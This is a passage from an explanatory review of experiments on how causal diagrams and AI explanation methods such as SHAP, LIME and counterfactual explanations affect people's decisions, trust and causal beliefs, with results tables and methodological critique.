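Some of the answers that the researchers counted as correct are disputable. One of the 2025 questions was about Robert, who has high blood pressure and whose mother has diabetes. The researchers counted blood pressure medication as the best way to reduce his risk of diabetes, reasoning that high blood pressure put him at risk. But high blood pressure might only indicate a higher risk without causing it, like the number of medicines in the hospital's table. Participants could follow the researchers' reasoning only if they assumed that treating the blood pressure would also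 lower the risk of diabetes.

Participants also drew on their own beliefs when choosing. One chose exercise because they thought people already take too many medicines. Another thought a healthy diet was the hardest option to keep up because it takes daily effort, and that exercising three times a week would be easier. A third thought diet was one of the easier options. Advice that someone will follow can be better than more effective advice that they won't, but the scoring did not account for this.

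The researchers assigned the information at random and scored everyone in the same way, so the information must have changed what people chose. Doubts about which answers were correct therefore do not explain the fall in accuracy. The scoring should even have favoured people who had the diagrams. For example, the diagram for Alan's question indicated that weight affects the risk of diabetes more than smoking does, and the researchers used this to rule out smoking less as the best answer. It is still uncertain how much worse the decisions were, because some answers marked wrong may have been reasonable, such as recommending a weekend walk because Jane would never keep to a diet.

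The evidence that familiarity causes the harm is weaker than the evidence that the harm occurs, because researchers did not assign familiarity at random. The questions about weight and finance differed from those about Bob in their diagrams and answer options, as well as in how much participants already knew about the topic. To separate these influences, researchers could teach only some participants about an invented system, then give everyone the same diagram and decision.

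## Complete causal diagrams compared with targeted ones

The diagrams about Jane's weight and James's savings contained causes that people did not need for the decision. These extra causes, rather than the familiarity of the topics, may have done the harm. Kleinberg and Marsh tested this in *Less is more* (2023) by comparing complete diagrams with much smaller ones in experiments with about 2,300 people.

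Computer scientists usually aim for complete causal diagrams. *Quantifying the Utility of Causal Models for Decision-Making*, by Korshakova, Marsh and Kleinberg, reviewed 234 papers from five AI conferences that proposed methods for learning causal models from data. Of these papers, 58% judged a method only by its accuracy, such as how many known causal relationships it recovered. None tested whether people could use the resulting model.

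### Decisions with large and small diagrams

In the first experiment, 263 participants advised fictional people who wanted to manage their weight. One was Maria, who often had hamburgers and beer with friends after work. She could choose a gluten-free bun, drink diet soda instead of beer, see her friends less or make her own hamburgers.

Some participants saw no diagram. Others saw a large diagram of the causes of body weight, adapted from a British government map with over 100 factors. The rest saw a different small diagram for each question, showing only the causal path to the answer the researchers had set as correct.

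Participants also answered questions about a dance-off between aliens who make each other dance faster or slower. In one question, Durk and Urv are dancing and the aim is to speed Urv up. The right answer was to remove Durk, and the small diagram showed only that Durk slows Urv down. The alien diagrams had the same structure as the weight diagrams, but participants had no prior beliefs about the aliens.

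A second experiment asked 300 people about twelve everyday topics, such as saving money and buying a house. The complete diagrams had 12 factors and between 12 and 16 arrows. These are the shares of correct answers in both experiments:

| Questions | No diagram | Complete diagram | Small diagram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 68.3% | 68.1% | 84.1% |
| Aliens | not tested | 62.6% | 81.4% |
| Twelve everyday topics | 59.0% | 60.4% | 72.5% |

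The small diagrams clearly improved accuracy. The alien questions show that a large diagram can be harder to use even when people have no prior beliefs for it to conflict with.

The complete diagrams made almost no difference on average. In the later experiments that assigned diagrams at random, accuracy with a complete diagram was between 4 points lower and 5 points higher than with no diagram, and none of these differences was significant. So the complete diagrams generally failed to help, rather than doing harm. But the average hides large differences between topics in the second experiment:

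| Topic | No diagram | Complete diagram | Small diagram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon footprint | 24% | 42% | 59% |
| Mental health | 34% | 51% | 56% |
| Donating to charity | 57% | 71% | 77% |
| Getting people to vote | 67% | 79% | 79% |
| Income taxes | 54% | 60% | 62% |
| Job satisfaction | 68% | 69% | 83% |
| Childhood obesity | 76% | 76% | 83% |
| Saving for retirement | 71% | 70% | 67% |
| Saving money | 64% | 56% | 62% |
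| COVID-19 | 56% | 43% | 66% |
| Buying a house | 73% | 58% | 68% |
| Picking a college | 44% | 28% | 50% |

With about 100 people in each group, a difference of 10 points on one topic could easily be due to chance. But a rough calculation suggests that the complete diagrams' effect varied more between topics than it normally would by chance. They probably improved some decisions, perhaps those about mental health and carbon footprints, and made others worse, perhaps those about houses and colleges. People given the small diagrams did better than people given the complete ones on ten of the twelve topics. They did slightly worse than people given no diagram on three, but those differences are small enough to be due to chance.

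Kleinberg and Marsh also repeated Zheng and colleagues' question about Jane with the arrows drawn in a new style, and the diagram lowered accuracy again. In the original study, nearly nine in ten people answered that question correctly without a diagram, so a diagram could lower accuracy much more than it could raise it. That can't fully explain the harm, because the complete diagram also seemed to lower accuracy on the college question, which fewer than half of people answered correctly without it.

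### Finding what is relevant

Kleinberg and Marsh consider two reasons why people struggle with complete diagrams. One, suggested by Zheng and colleagues, is that people may find it hard to fit the information with what they already believe. For example, someone who thinks that several diets control weight may not know which of them "healthy diet" refers to. The other is that people may find it hard to work out which part of the diagram matters for the decision.

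A third pair of experiments helps to separate these explanations. Some participants saw the complete diagram with the small diagram's path coloured orange. The researchers had told them that orange might mark the information most important for the question.

| Questions | No diagram | Complete diagram | Complete diagram with highlighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 65.4% | 61.5% | 75.7% |
| Twelve everyday topics | 65.8% | 65.1% | 81.1% |
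| Aliens | not tested | 56.2% | 62.0% |

Highlighting raised accuracy by 16 points on the everyday topics and 14 points on weight, even though the highlighted and plain diagrams contain the same information. If people's only difficulty were fitting this information in with their beliefs, highlighting should have made no difference. Kleinberg and Marsh conclude that the main difficulty is finding what is relevant, although they don't rule out that prior beliefs also contribute.

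This is a reasonable conclusion, but highlighting might also leave people with less information to reconcile with their beliefs. Someone unsure what "healthy diet" means doesn't have to decide if the orange path is about exercise. She can ignore the rest of the diagram, including the parts that conflict with her beliefs. People may therefore try to use less of the information in the highlighted version, even though both versions contain the same amount.

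The alien questions are a better test of whether people struggled mainly to find the relevant path, because they had no beliefs about aliens to reconcile with the diagrams. If that was the main difficulty, highlighting the path should have helped with the aliens too, but it raised accuracy by only 6 points, which was not significant. A rough 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 2 points to a rise of 13, so highlighting may have helped nearly as much as it did with weight, or not at all. The first experiment supports the relevance explanation more clearly, since cutting the alien diagrams down to the relevant path raised accuracy by 19 points.

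Later evidence suggests that beliefs matter as well. In the 2025 study of how people explained their choices, Kleinberg and colleagues found that people who said a causal text partly matched their beliefs were less accurate. The same person could face both difficulties, because she has to find the relevant part of a diagram and then decide whether she believes it.

### How much extra information is too much

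In the fourth experiment, 400 people answered the questions about the twelve topics. Some saw the small diagram with two factors and two arrows added from the complete diagram. These additions did not change which answers were correct.

| Diagram | Correct |
|---|---|
| None | 54.0% |
| Small | 74.6% |
| Small, with two extra factors | 63.3% |
| Complete | 58.6% |

Two extra factors lowered accuracy by 11 points. Kleinberg and Marsh infer that the presence of unnecessary information may matter more than the amount. People with the slightly larger diagram scored 9 points higher than people with no diagram. This difference was not significant, but the larger diagram may have kept some of the benefit.

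Korshakova and colleagues found a much gentler decline. They asked 598 people eight questions about topics such as changing career and buying a car, with diagrams of six sizes.

| Factors in the diagram | Correct |
|---|---|
| 2 | 76% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 5 | 76% |
| 7 | 73% |
| 9 | 71% |
| 11 | 70% |

Scores were 6 points lower with 11 factors than with 2, about half the drop seen with two extra factors in the other study. Korshakova and colleagues did not test people without a diagram, so their results can't show whether the largest diagrams were better or worse than no diagram.

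The kind of information added may explain the difference. In *Less is more*, the extra factors were often connected with a wrong answer. In one question, Erica was raising money online for her cat's dental surgery, and one wrong answer was to make all donations anonymous but send thank-you notes. The larger diagram showed that public recognition encourages people to give, which should have ruled this answer out. But someone who looked at the diagram quickly might have connected recognition with thank-you notes and chosen that answer, much as people may have done with Jane's weekend walk.

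Korshakova and colleagues used only positive relationships, so their participants never had to use an arrow to reject an answer. In a second experiment, with 797 people, the arrangement of the diagram also seemed to matter. Some diagrams included a feedback loop, such as one in which staying focused improves time management, which in turn makes it easier to stay focused. People with these diagrams got 74% of the questions right, compared with 69% for people whose diagrams had the same number of factors and arrows but no loop. The researchers suggest that loops prompt people to think about the whole system, though they tested only one simple kind.

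### Informing people or steering them

A more serious problem with the small diagrams is that they contain only the path to the answer the researchers had set as correct, so the researchers had to know the answer before drawing them. For example, Korshakova and colleagues asked how Jay, who runs a small company and works over 60 hours a week, could best manage his time. The smallest diagram had an arrow from "delegation" to "effective time management", and the correct answer was to hire more employees and delegate technical tasks. A participant could have chosen that answer by matching the words, without thinking about causes. Korshakova and colleagues acknowledge that larger diagrams may lower accuracy partly by making the matching factor harder to find.

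The same concern applies to highlighting, perhaps more strongly, because the researchers told people what the orange meant. People might have been more accurate because they followed the hint rather than because they reasoned better about causes.

A fourth weight question in the first experiment helps to test this. Daniel wanted to lose weight, and spent his weekends watching television and cooking. He could add vegetables to his recipes, which would improve his diet directly, or fast-forward through the commercials, which might improve it by reducing the number of food advertisements he saw. The small diagram showed the chain from advertisements to diet to weight. Kleinberg and Marsh left the question out of their accuracy figures because they thought either answer was defensible. The table also gives results from the highlighting experiment, which included the same question.

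| What people saw | Add vegetables | Skip the commercials |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment: no diagram | 96% | 1% |
| First experiment: complete diagram | 85% | 12% |
| First experiment: small diagram | 55% | 44% |
| Highlighting experiment: no diagram | 93% | 3% |
| Highlighting experiment: complete diagram | 80% | 13% |
| Highlighting experiment: highlighted diagram | 64% | 33% |

Hardly anyone thought of skipping the commercials as the best advice until a diagram drew attention to food advertisements. The small diagram showed only one path, and skipping the commercials helps Daniel only if it leads him to eat better. According to the diagram, eating vegetables was therefore the safer choice, yet people were much less likely to recommend it when they had the diagram. A distant cause might be the better target in a larger system, where it can affect the outcome along several paths.

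The small diagram showed both causes, so people weren't just choosing the only one they could see. Kleinberg and Marsh suggest that it made the advertisements look like the start of the causal chain, where people prefer to intervene. The complete diagram includes other distant causes that could also look like the start. The experiment with aliens had a similar result. With a small diagram, 37% of people chose the direct cause and 50% the distant one, while with a complete diagram, 56% chose the direct cause and 26% the distant one. In *It's Complicated*, an earlier paper on the weight experiments, Kleinberg and Marsh warned that diagrams could push people towards distant causes even when this is undesirable.

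Steering people is sometimes right. A doctor who knows the best treatment should recommend it, and a short diagram may be a good way to explain why. People also can't have copied every answer from the small diagrams, since they still got about a quarter of the questions on everyday topics wrong. But a small diagram could probably steer people towards a bad answer as well as a good one. Researchers could test this by drawing small diagrams that point to wrong answers and counting how many people follow them.

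Diagrams could also cover the causes behind all the available options. This would be a fairer test of a targeted explanation, because information that rules out an option matters as much to the decision as information that supports one. The diagrams with two extra factors came closest to this. For Erica, the factor about public recognition was useful because it counted against one of the answers. Yet people with these diagrams did much worse than people who saw only the path to the right answer.

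*Less is more* is therefore strong evidence for showing people only the path to the right answer, but weaker evidence for showing them everything that bears on a decision. A hospital that already knew the nurse should check her patient's tablets could tell her so. If it doesn't know, it can't decide what to leave out the way the researchers did.

### Leaving out causes that people expect

A smaller diagram may also be less convincing. In *Absence Makes the Trust in Causal Models Grow Stronger*, Kleinberg and colleagues studied the effect of leaving a cause out of a diagram. They first asked 72 people what causes various things, such as grey hair, and noted the causes they mentioned most and least often. Then they showed 150 other people diagrams with four to six factors on eight of these topics. Some diagrams were complete, some lacked the most frequently mentioned cause (ageing, for grey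 hair), and some lacked the least frequently mentioned one (illness). Participants rated each diagram from 0 to 6.

| Rating | Expected cause missing | Complete | Unexpected cause missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the information | 3.95 | 4.27 | 4.50 |
| Belief in the relationships | 4.23 | 4.55 | 4.72 |
| Fit with what they already knew | 4.01 | 4.29 | 4.62 |
| Ability to explain it to a friend | 4.03 | 4.30 | 4.53 |
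| Help with making decisions | 3.63 | 3.90 | 4.01 |

Leaving out an expected cause lowered all five ratings, whereas leaving out an unexpected one raised trust, fit and ability to explain, and made no clear difference to the other two. So people did not always trust a diagram more when it contained more information.

People also interpreted the omissions differently. When an expected cause was missing, they blamed the creator's lack of knowledge in 29% of responses, compared with 18% when an unexpected cause was missing. When the missing cause was unexpected, they more often thought experts disagreed. A nurse might doubt the hospital's table if it left out previous admissions, even though she can't do anything about them.

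Shortening a causal chain seems to be safer than removing it entirely. In a second experiment, 149 people rated diagrams that lacked either the first or the last step before an effect, and their ratings were about the same as for complete diagrams. The most common reason people gave, in over 40% of responses, was that the rest of the diagram implied the missing step.

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that when people expect a false cause, a diagram should include it and indicate that it has no effect. For example, a diagram about catching colds could show that cold air isn't a cause. This might increase trust, but it would also add a factor that nobody needs for the decision, and such additions may lower accuracy. It is unclear how the two effects would balance, because *Less is more* measured decisions but not trust, and the experiments on omission measured ratings but not decisions.

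The changes in trust were also small, at about a quarter to a third of a point. But each diagram lacked only one cause, whereas the small diagrams about everyday topics left out most of the twelve factors in the complete versions, so readers might find several expected causes missing. Highlighting could avoid this problem because it keeps all the causes in view, although Kleinberg and Marsh note that its effect on trust still needs testing.

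### What people want and what they need

In the fifth experiment, 800 people chose how much information they received. They first saw an example of each kind of diagram. Then, before each of the same twelve questions, they learned the topic and could ask for no information, just the basics, the basics plus a little extra, or everything.

| Choice | Share of choices | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| No information | 21% | 64.6% |
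| The basics | 42% | 80.2% |
| The basics plus a little extra | 23% | 77.0% |
| All the information | 14% | 69.7% |

People did best when they chose the basics, but the experiment doesn't show that those who chose the complete diagram would have done better with a smaller one. Someone may ask for all the information about taxes because she finds taxes hard, and then do badly for the same reason. The statistical analysis accounted for some people and some topics having higher accuracy than others, but not for people asking for more information on the topics they personally find difficult.

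Choice may also have changed how people used the diagrams. When the researchers assigned diagrams at random, two extra factors lowered accuracy by 11 points. When people chose their own diagrams, the gap was 3 points and not statistically significant. Perhaps people who asked for a little extra information were more willing or able to read it.

People like complex explanations of complex events, yet participants asked for the complete diagram only 14% of the time. Saying that an explanation is satisfying takes little effort, but a larger diagram takes longer to read. Participants received the same payment whichever diagram they chose, so they had a reason to pick a quicker one.

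*Building compressed causal models of the world* suggests a more flattering explanation, that people prefer the simplest causal model available unless simplifying it would remove details that could help with decisions they expect to make. In six studies with 2,364 people, participants' preferences fitted this theory. If it is right, people have some sense of how much detail they need. In the fifth experiment, however, participants had to choose a diagram before they saw the question. Someone who knew only that the question would be about donating to charity could not have guessed that it would concern a cat's dental surgery, or which causes would matter.

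Judging by the results of the randomized experiments, 37% of the choices were for too much information (more than the basics) and 21% for too little (none at all). People who chose a small diagram did better than people who chose none on eleven of the twelve topics. People who declined information felt slightly more confident about the topics (an average of 4.92 out of 7) than those who asked for everything (4.46). But more confident people were slightly less accurate overall (a correlation of -0.15). Participants rated their confidence after answering the questions, so the ratings may partly reflect how hard the questions seemed.

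People with graduate degrees benefited least from the small diagram. When they chose it, they got 65% of the questions right, compared with 78% for people who had not gone beyond high school and 79% for people with a bachelor's degree. Kleinberg and Marsh suggest that highly educated people may have distrusted the small diagrams because they thought important factors were missing. Participants in this experiment didn't rate their trust in the diagrams, so we can't tell from it whether that was the reason.

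## How people read a model's explanation as an account of the world

The small diagrams in *Less is more* described the world, so people who believed and acted on them were using them as intended. A feature attribution instead describes a model. Software produced each number in the hospital's table by altering the patient's record and measuring how the model's output changed, but the table looks like a list of reasons why he might come back.

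### How a feature attribution is computed

SHAP, one of the most popular explanation methods, uses a formula that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing the gains from cooperation. If several people earn a sum together, the formula gives each person the average amount they add on joining the group, across every order in which the members could have joined. SHAP treats the features as the members and the prediction as the sum.

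Suppose a model has two features, A and B. Its output is 10 with neither, 30 with only A, 20 with only B, and 60 with both.

| Order | Added by A | Added by B |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 30 − 10 = 20 | 60 − 30 = 30 |
| B, then A | 60 − 20 = 40 | 20 − 10 = 10 |
| Average | 30 | 20 |

The attribution starts from the baseline of 10, gives 30 to A and 20 to B, and so reaches the prediction of 60. With *n* features, the share of feature *i* is

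φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (*n* − |S| − 1)! / *n*!] × [v(S ∪ {*i*}) − v(S)].

Here S is a set of features that doesn't include *i*, |S| is the number of features in it, and v(S) is the output when only those features are available. The sum covers every such set. The first bracket is the share of feature orderings in which exactly the features in S come before *i*, and the second is how much adding *i* then changes the output.

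Most models need a value for every feature, so the software can't leave one out. It commonly fills the gap with values from other patients and averages the outputs. The eight features in the hospital's table have 256 combinations, and 30 features have over a billion, so for larger models the software usually has to estimate the answer.

The attribution also doesn't show that the features in the two-feature model interact. By itself, A adds 20 points and B adds 10, which would bring the output to 40. The output is 60 because A and B add another 20 points when they are present together. The formula splits those 20 points equally between the two features. A different model with outputs of 10, 40, 30 and 60 has no interaction, yet its attribution is the same.

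The difference matters to anyone who wants to know what the model would predict without A. In the model with the interaction, the output would fall from 60 to 20. In the model without it, the output would fall to 30, the result of subtracting A's share. For the same reason, subtracting the 14 points for previous admissions from the hospital patient's 50% gives only a rough idea of what the model would predict without them. Taking many medicines might raise the model's estimate mainly for people who live alone. A nurse would want to know that, but the table would list the two features separately.

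LIME, another popular method, makes many slightly altered copies of a record and runs them through the model. It then fits a simple formula to the outputs, giving the most influence to the copies closest to the original. The formula gives each feature a fixed weight, and these weights are the explanation. Both LIME and SHAP measure only how the model responds to different inputs, without checking what happened to the patients.

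### From the model to the patient

Imagine a simpler hospital model that uses only one feature, whether a patient takes many medicines. The hospital has 1,000 patients. Severely ill patients have a 40% chance of coming back and the others have a 10% chance, and the medicines don't change the chance for either group.

| | Severely ill | Less ill | Share who return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many medicines | 400 | 100 | 34% |
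| Few medicines | 100 | 400 | 16% |

Overall, 25% of patients return, so the attribution for a patient with many medicines is a baseline of 25% plus 9 percentage points for the medicines, making 34%. This describes the model exactly. But if a nurse took away a severely ill patient's tablets and updated his record, the model's estimate would fall to 16% while his real chance of returning would stay at 40%, or rise if the tablets had been keeping him well.

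The "+4" for medicines in the original table could mislead readers in the same way. A model with an accurate measure of how ill each patient was might not need the number of medicines.

Attributions can also make real causes look unimportant. Developers often fit models with a penalty for relying on many features. Tešić and Hahn (2022) point out in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions* that this can shrink the influence of a genuine cause or remove it from the model. Models can also use features that are effects of what they predict. Expensive clothes, for example, may help a model identify people with high salaries, because a high salary pays for the clothes.

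### Counterfactual explanations and causal beliefs

A counterfactual explanation may be especially easy to misread, because people use similar sentences to talk about causes. Tešić and Hahn describe earlier research about a runner with a sprained ankle who takes a painkiller, becomes tired and loses a race. People are more likely to say the painkiller caused the loss if she could have taken a different one without this side effect than if the other painkiller would have made her tired too.

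In Tešić and Hahn's first experiment, 93 people advised a friend called Tom, who wanted a higher salary. They considered nine factors, including a master's degree, an office plant, expensive haircuts and a penthouse apartment. Some people heard nothing about AI. Others learned that an AI system used these factors and had predicted that Tom earned less than £30,000. The rest also received a counterfactual explanation for each factor, for example, that the system would have predicted at least £30,000 if Tom had owned an office plant.

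For each factor, participants answered, on a scale from 0 to 100, whether they would expect employees with it to earn more. They also rated how strongly they would recommend that Tom get it to try to raise his salary. Someone who understands the difference between correlation and causation could give the penthouse a high rating on the first question and a low one on the second.

People who saw the explanations recommended the changes more strongly than people who saw only the prediction or heard nothing about AI. But their expectations about who earns more did not differ significantly from those of people who saw only the prediction. The explanations therefore seem to have made the factors look more like causes, not just like better predictors. They did not significantly change recommendations about the master's degree or about working in the public or private sector, which people already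 thought could affect Tom's salary.

The effect was fairly small, so Tešić and Hahn repeated the experiment with 271 people and found it again. This time, half of the participants also read a note that AI systems learn correlations, and that a factor correlated with a higher salary does not necessarily cause one. For people who received explanations, the note added that the explanations were also about correlations. The note lowered this group's recommendations enough that they no longer differed significantly from those of people who saw only the prediction.

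This is good evidence that a warning can help, but participants saw the note on its own page and again before answering the questions about each factor. Nurses might soon stop reading a warning that appeared with every patient. The note may not have removed all of the AI's influence either, because in the second experiment, seeing the prediction without an explanation also significantly changed people's recommendations.

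The recommendations may also be an imperfect measure of people's beliefs about causes. A participant who read about the office plant might have assumed the researchers had a reason to mention it, and moved the slider up a little without believing that plants raise salaries. The note could have corrected this assumption rather than a causal belief.

Each explanation in these experiments mentioned only one factor. Tešić and Hahn suggest that explanations combining several factors might influence causal beliefs less, because simpler explanations tend to be more persuasive. They add that longer explanations might take more time to read and be less satisfying. If they are right, shortening the hospital's table could make it easier to use but also make the remaining entries look more like causes. Tešić and Hahn also expect people to mistake a model's explanation for an account of the world at least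 as often in unfamiliar subjects, where they have weaker expectations.

### Adopting the model's weights

People can also put too much faith in a model's weights without mistaking them for causes. Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz studied this in *Expl(AI)ned* (2021) with an investment game played by 607 people. Each investor could keep 10 units of money or lend them to a borrower. Investors who lent the money ended up with 20 units if the borrower repaid and nothing otherwise, so lending paid off on average only if the borrower was more than 50% likely to repay.

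The borrowers were real people who had made their decisions in an earlier study. Investors knew ten things about each borrower, including gender and measures of patience, competitiveness and agreeableness. After some rounds without the model, all the investors played 20 rounds in which they saw its predictions, which were correct for 69.8% of the borrowers. About half of the investors also saw LIME explanations, with green bars for traits that counted towards a prediction of repayment and red bars for traits that counted against it.

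The table shows how much the explanations changed each trait's influence on decisions to invest, in percentage points per standard deviation of the trait.

| Trait | Change in influence | Importance in the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Competitiveness | +7.9 | Highest |
| Gender | +4.9 | High |
| Patience | +3.9 | High |
| Agreeableness | −4.7 | Low |

Investors who saw explanations paid more attention to the traits with the longest bars and less to agreeableness. They were also less inclined to invest on the model's prediction of repayment alone. Bauer and colleagues describe them as less willing to trust competitive, impatient men, even those who seemed warm and considerate.

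The experiment also included rounds after the AI's help had ended. Bauer and colleagues report that the explanations changed investors' beliefs about which traits mattered, but unevenly. They interpret this unevenness as confirmation bias, the tendency to accept information that fits existing beliefs and discount information that doesn't. Investors' trust in the model's accuracy also affected how much their beliefs changed. Bauer and colleagues warn that explanations could reinforce stereotypes. For example, an investor who already distrusted men might become more confident in that view after seeing a red bar beside "male".

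Adopting the model's weights could be reasonable. The investors wanted to predict what borrowers would do, not change it, so a correlation was useful even if it was not causal. The developers had also fitted the model to the decisions of 1,054 people, far more than any investor had seen. But each set of bars described only the model's prediction for one borrower, and the model was wrong about 30% of the time. Someone who drew a general rule about men from a few of these displays would be mistaking information about the model for evidence about people.

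### How people check an explanation against their own beliefs

In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) asked 26 people to think aloud while they used explanations of a model's predictions. Half judged whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, and the other half guessed someone's profession from an online biography. Each person first judged 16 cases alone and later judged the same cases again with the model's predictions, 10 of which were right and 6 wrong.

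Participants saw LIME feature attributions for half of the cases. For the other half, they saw the two most similar people in the model's training data, with the model's prediction and the true answer for each.

Participants overruled the model when they had a strong opinion about the answer, disagreed with how the model used a feature, or noticed a sign that the prediction was unreliable. One ignored a prediction about a truck driver because he knew that some drivers earn a lot. Participants with no clear opinion looked harder at the explanation, but they tended to accept the prediction if they found nothing wrong with the explanation or could not make sense of it. One participant studied an attribution for a long time, remarked that it "doesn't seem unbelievable", and followed the model.

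People also used their own knowledge to invent reasons for the model's output. The explanations contained only words and weights, with no reasons connecting them. One participant saw a prediction of "professor" beside a biography with medical words highlighted, decided the person could be a professor of medicine, and accepted the prediction. Others saw the occupation "engineer", imagined a particular kind of engineer, and then judged whether the weight was reasonable.

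Most of these people had graduate degrees, and 42% considered themselves experts in machine learning. They may have known that a weight describes a model, but they still needed something to compare it with, and they used their own idea of how the world works.

The table shows how often they reached the right answer when the model was wrong, with both tasks combined.

| Answer before seeing the model's prediction | Right in the end, with attributions | Right in the end, with similar cases |
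|---|---|---|
| Right | 13 of 31 (42%) | 24 of 38 (63%) |
| Wrong | 3 of 47 (6%) | 10 of 40 (25%) |

When people saw attributions, they gave up more than half of the right answers they had reached alone. Some complained that the highlighted words distracted them from reading the biography. With similar cases, people could read the biography first and then look at the examples. Overall accuracy was also higher with similar cases, though Chen, Liao and colleagues treat these comparisons as exploratory because the study was small.

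The similar cases also gave people a clear reason to doubt some predictions. The model had been wrong about both similar people in 23 of the 78 cases where its new prediction was wrong, and in none of the 130 cases where it was right. Participants answered correctly in 20 of those 23 cases.

### Why explanations of a model cannot reveal its errors by themselves

The success of the similar cases fits the formal argument by Chen, Feng and colleagues that people need knowledge of the task to recognise a model's errors from its explanations. Let *f* be the rule that gives the true answer for every case, and *g* the model. For a patient with record X, the true answer is *f*(X) and the prediction is *g*(X).

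Software calculates an explanation E from the model and the record. Once *g* and X are fixed, E therefore cannot depend on whether the patient really returns, and

P(*f*(X) | X, *g*, E) = P(*f*(X) | X, *g*).

The explanation contains no evidence about the patient beyond what is already in the model and his record. If the prediction is the best the model can make, someone who knows nothing about the task can do no better than accept it every time. With or without an explanation, that person can at most match the model's accuracy.

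Chen, Feng and colleagues imagine an alien who understands no human language and has to sort articles by topic. If a display highlights the word "basketball", the alien can learn that the model associates this string of symbols with sport and predict how the model will label other articles. But the alien cannot tell whether those labels are correct.

At the opposite extreme, Guo and colleagues' ideal reasoner also gains nothing from the explanation. So an explanation can help only people, such as nurses, who know something about the task but can't make full use of that knowledge on their own.

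This conclusion applies only when the explanation comes entirely from the model. It does not apply to the similar cases in the think-aloud study, because they included true answers, which are evidence about the world. Developers could also add the model's past error rate to an explanation. Chen, Feng and colleagues, for instance, suggest reporting how often the model has been right when it relied heavily on a particular word.

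The argument also depends on the person judging a single case with fixed knowledge. Even a nurse who began with no idea when the model was unreliable could gradually learn this by seeing hundreds of tables and later finding out which patients had returned.

A screen may also show less than the model calculated. If it displays only "likely to return", the nurse can't tell whether the estimate was 51% or 99%, and an attribution may restore some of this information. In the think-aloud study, the weights for and against the prediction nearly cancelled out in 41 of the 78 cases where the model was wrong, but in only 23 of the 130 where it was right. Someone could use this pattern to spot doubtful predictions without knowing anything about salaries or professions, although accepting the prediction might still be the best guess. Few participants noticed it, and they reached the right answer in only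 9 of the 41 cases.

Knowledge of the task helps only if it is correct and people think to use it. Suppose an app explains that a man is under the drink-driving limit because he drank on an empty stomach. Most people know that an empty stomach makes alcohol act faster, so they would notice the mistake. They would probably miss a similar mistake about a chemical's safety rating.

People can also reject a feature that is informative. Chen, Feng and colleagues discuss a model that used the word "Chicago" as a sign that a hotel review was fake. The word was informative because the fake reviews in the data came from people paid to write about Chicago hotels, and people who make up a stay are less likely to mention details such as the street. A reader who relied on common sense might wrongly reject the model's prediction, but could learn something new about fake reviews by working out the reason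 for it.

### An experiment on removing people's knowledge

Chen, Feng and colleagues also tested how much people's knowledge affects their agreement with a model. They asked 242 people to use two features, age and education, to judge whether someone earned more than $50,000. Participants saw a prediction and which feature had mattered more to it. For 106 participants, the researchers replaced the feature names with "A" and "B" so that these people could not use what they knew about incomes.

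People who saw the anonymous features agreed with 71% of the predictions, compared with 54% for people who saw the real names, as would be expected if people follow a model when they have no basis for disagreeing. But the researchers had deliberately made half of the predictions conflict with common beliefs about income, which gave people who saw the real names many reasons to disagree. The researchers also invented the predictions and did not measure accuracy, and they note that the experiment does not directly test their theorems.

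One comparison covered 70 participants who believed that education affects income more than age does, and that income rises with both. They agreed with 91% of predictions when both the prediction and the explanation fitted these beliefs, such as a high income for a young person with a master's degree, explained by education. They still agreed 84% of the time when the explanation for the same kind of prediction was the person's age, which contradicted their belief that income rises with age.

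The difference of 7 percentage points was statistically significant, so the explanation had some influence. But when the prediction conflicted with people's beliefs, they agreed only about a quarter of the time, whichever feature the explanation named. They judged mostly by whether the prediction matched what they already believed. That can be sensible when someone knows the subject well, but a nurse who already expects a frail patient to return may accept a table of implausible reasons and miss the evidence that the model is unreliable.

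## Whether explanations of predictions improve decisions

Chen, Feng and colleagues' experiment measured agreement with a model, not accuracy. To find out whether explanations improve decisions, researchers need a real model and known answers. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) used both in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*. In an unusually direct test of a complete explanation, they showed some people every number in a model, hid the numbers from others, and gave both groups the same predictions.

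### Showing people the whole model

Across four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of flats on New York's Upper West Side. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each flat, such as its floor area and its distance from the subway, and nearly everyone also saw a model's estimate of the price. The model multiplied facts by fixed weights and added up the results. One version used only two of the facts, adding $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. The other version used all eight. Some participants could see the weights, and others could not.

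In the first experiment, participants practised on ten flats and then judged twelve more. The last two were unusual one-bedroom flats, one with two bathrooms and the other with three. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it valued the three-bathroom flat at $700,000 more than an identical flat with one bathroom, and its estimate was much too high. Participants who noticed the problem could give a lower estimate.

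Seeing the weights made people worse at correcting the model's mistake on this flat, because they stayed closer to its estimate than people who could not see them. For the less extreme flat, with two bathrooms, seeing the weights made no clear difference to how far people moved from the model's estimate. The researchers then changed the experiment to find out why.

| Experiment | People | What was new | Were people worse at correcting the model when they saw its weights? |
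|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | | Yes |
| 2 | 750 | Prices typical of the whole US | Yes |
| 3 | 1,000 | People priced every flat before they met the model | No clear difference |
| 4 | 800 | Some people saw a warning about the odd flats | Yes without the warning, no clear difference with it |

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the cause was information overload, in that people were too busy with the weights to notice the bathrooms. The third and fourth experiments fit this explanation, since people who had already priced the flats themselves or had read a warning were more likely to realize that the layout was odd.

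However, the fourth experiment used only the two-weight version of the model, and two numbers are unlikely to overwhelm people. Perhaps the weights distracted them, or a price looks more justified when people can see how it was calculated. In that case, even a very short explanation could make people less likely to notice an error.

In the first two experiments, participants guessed the model's estimate before they saw it, and their guess stayed on the screen. People who couldn't see the weights guessed too low for the odd flats, apparently because they assumed the model would allow for the layout. These low guesses may have pulled their own estimates down, in the right direction. But the fourth experiment left out the guessing, and showing the weights still did harm when participants weren't warned.

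For ordinary flats, the model's estimates were closer to the real prices than people's were, so people would have done best to copy them. Those who saw the two weights were the best at guessing the model's estimates, yet they followed the model no more closely than people who had the eight-fact black box. In both of the first two experiments, those who saw all eight weights strayed furthest from the model and made the largest errors, though the researchers had not planned this comparison.

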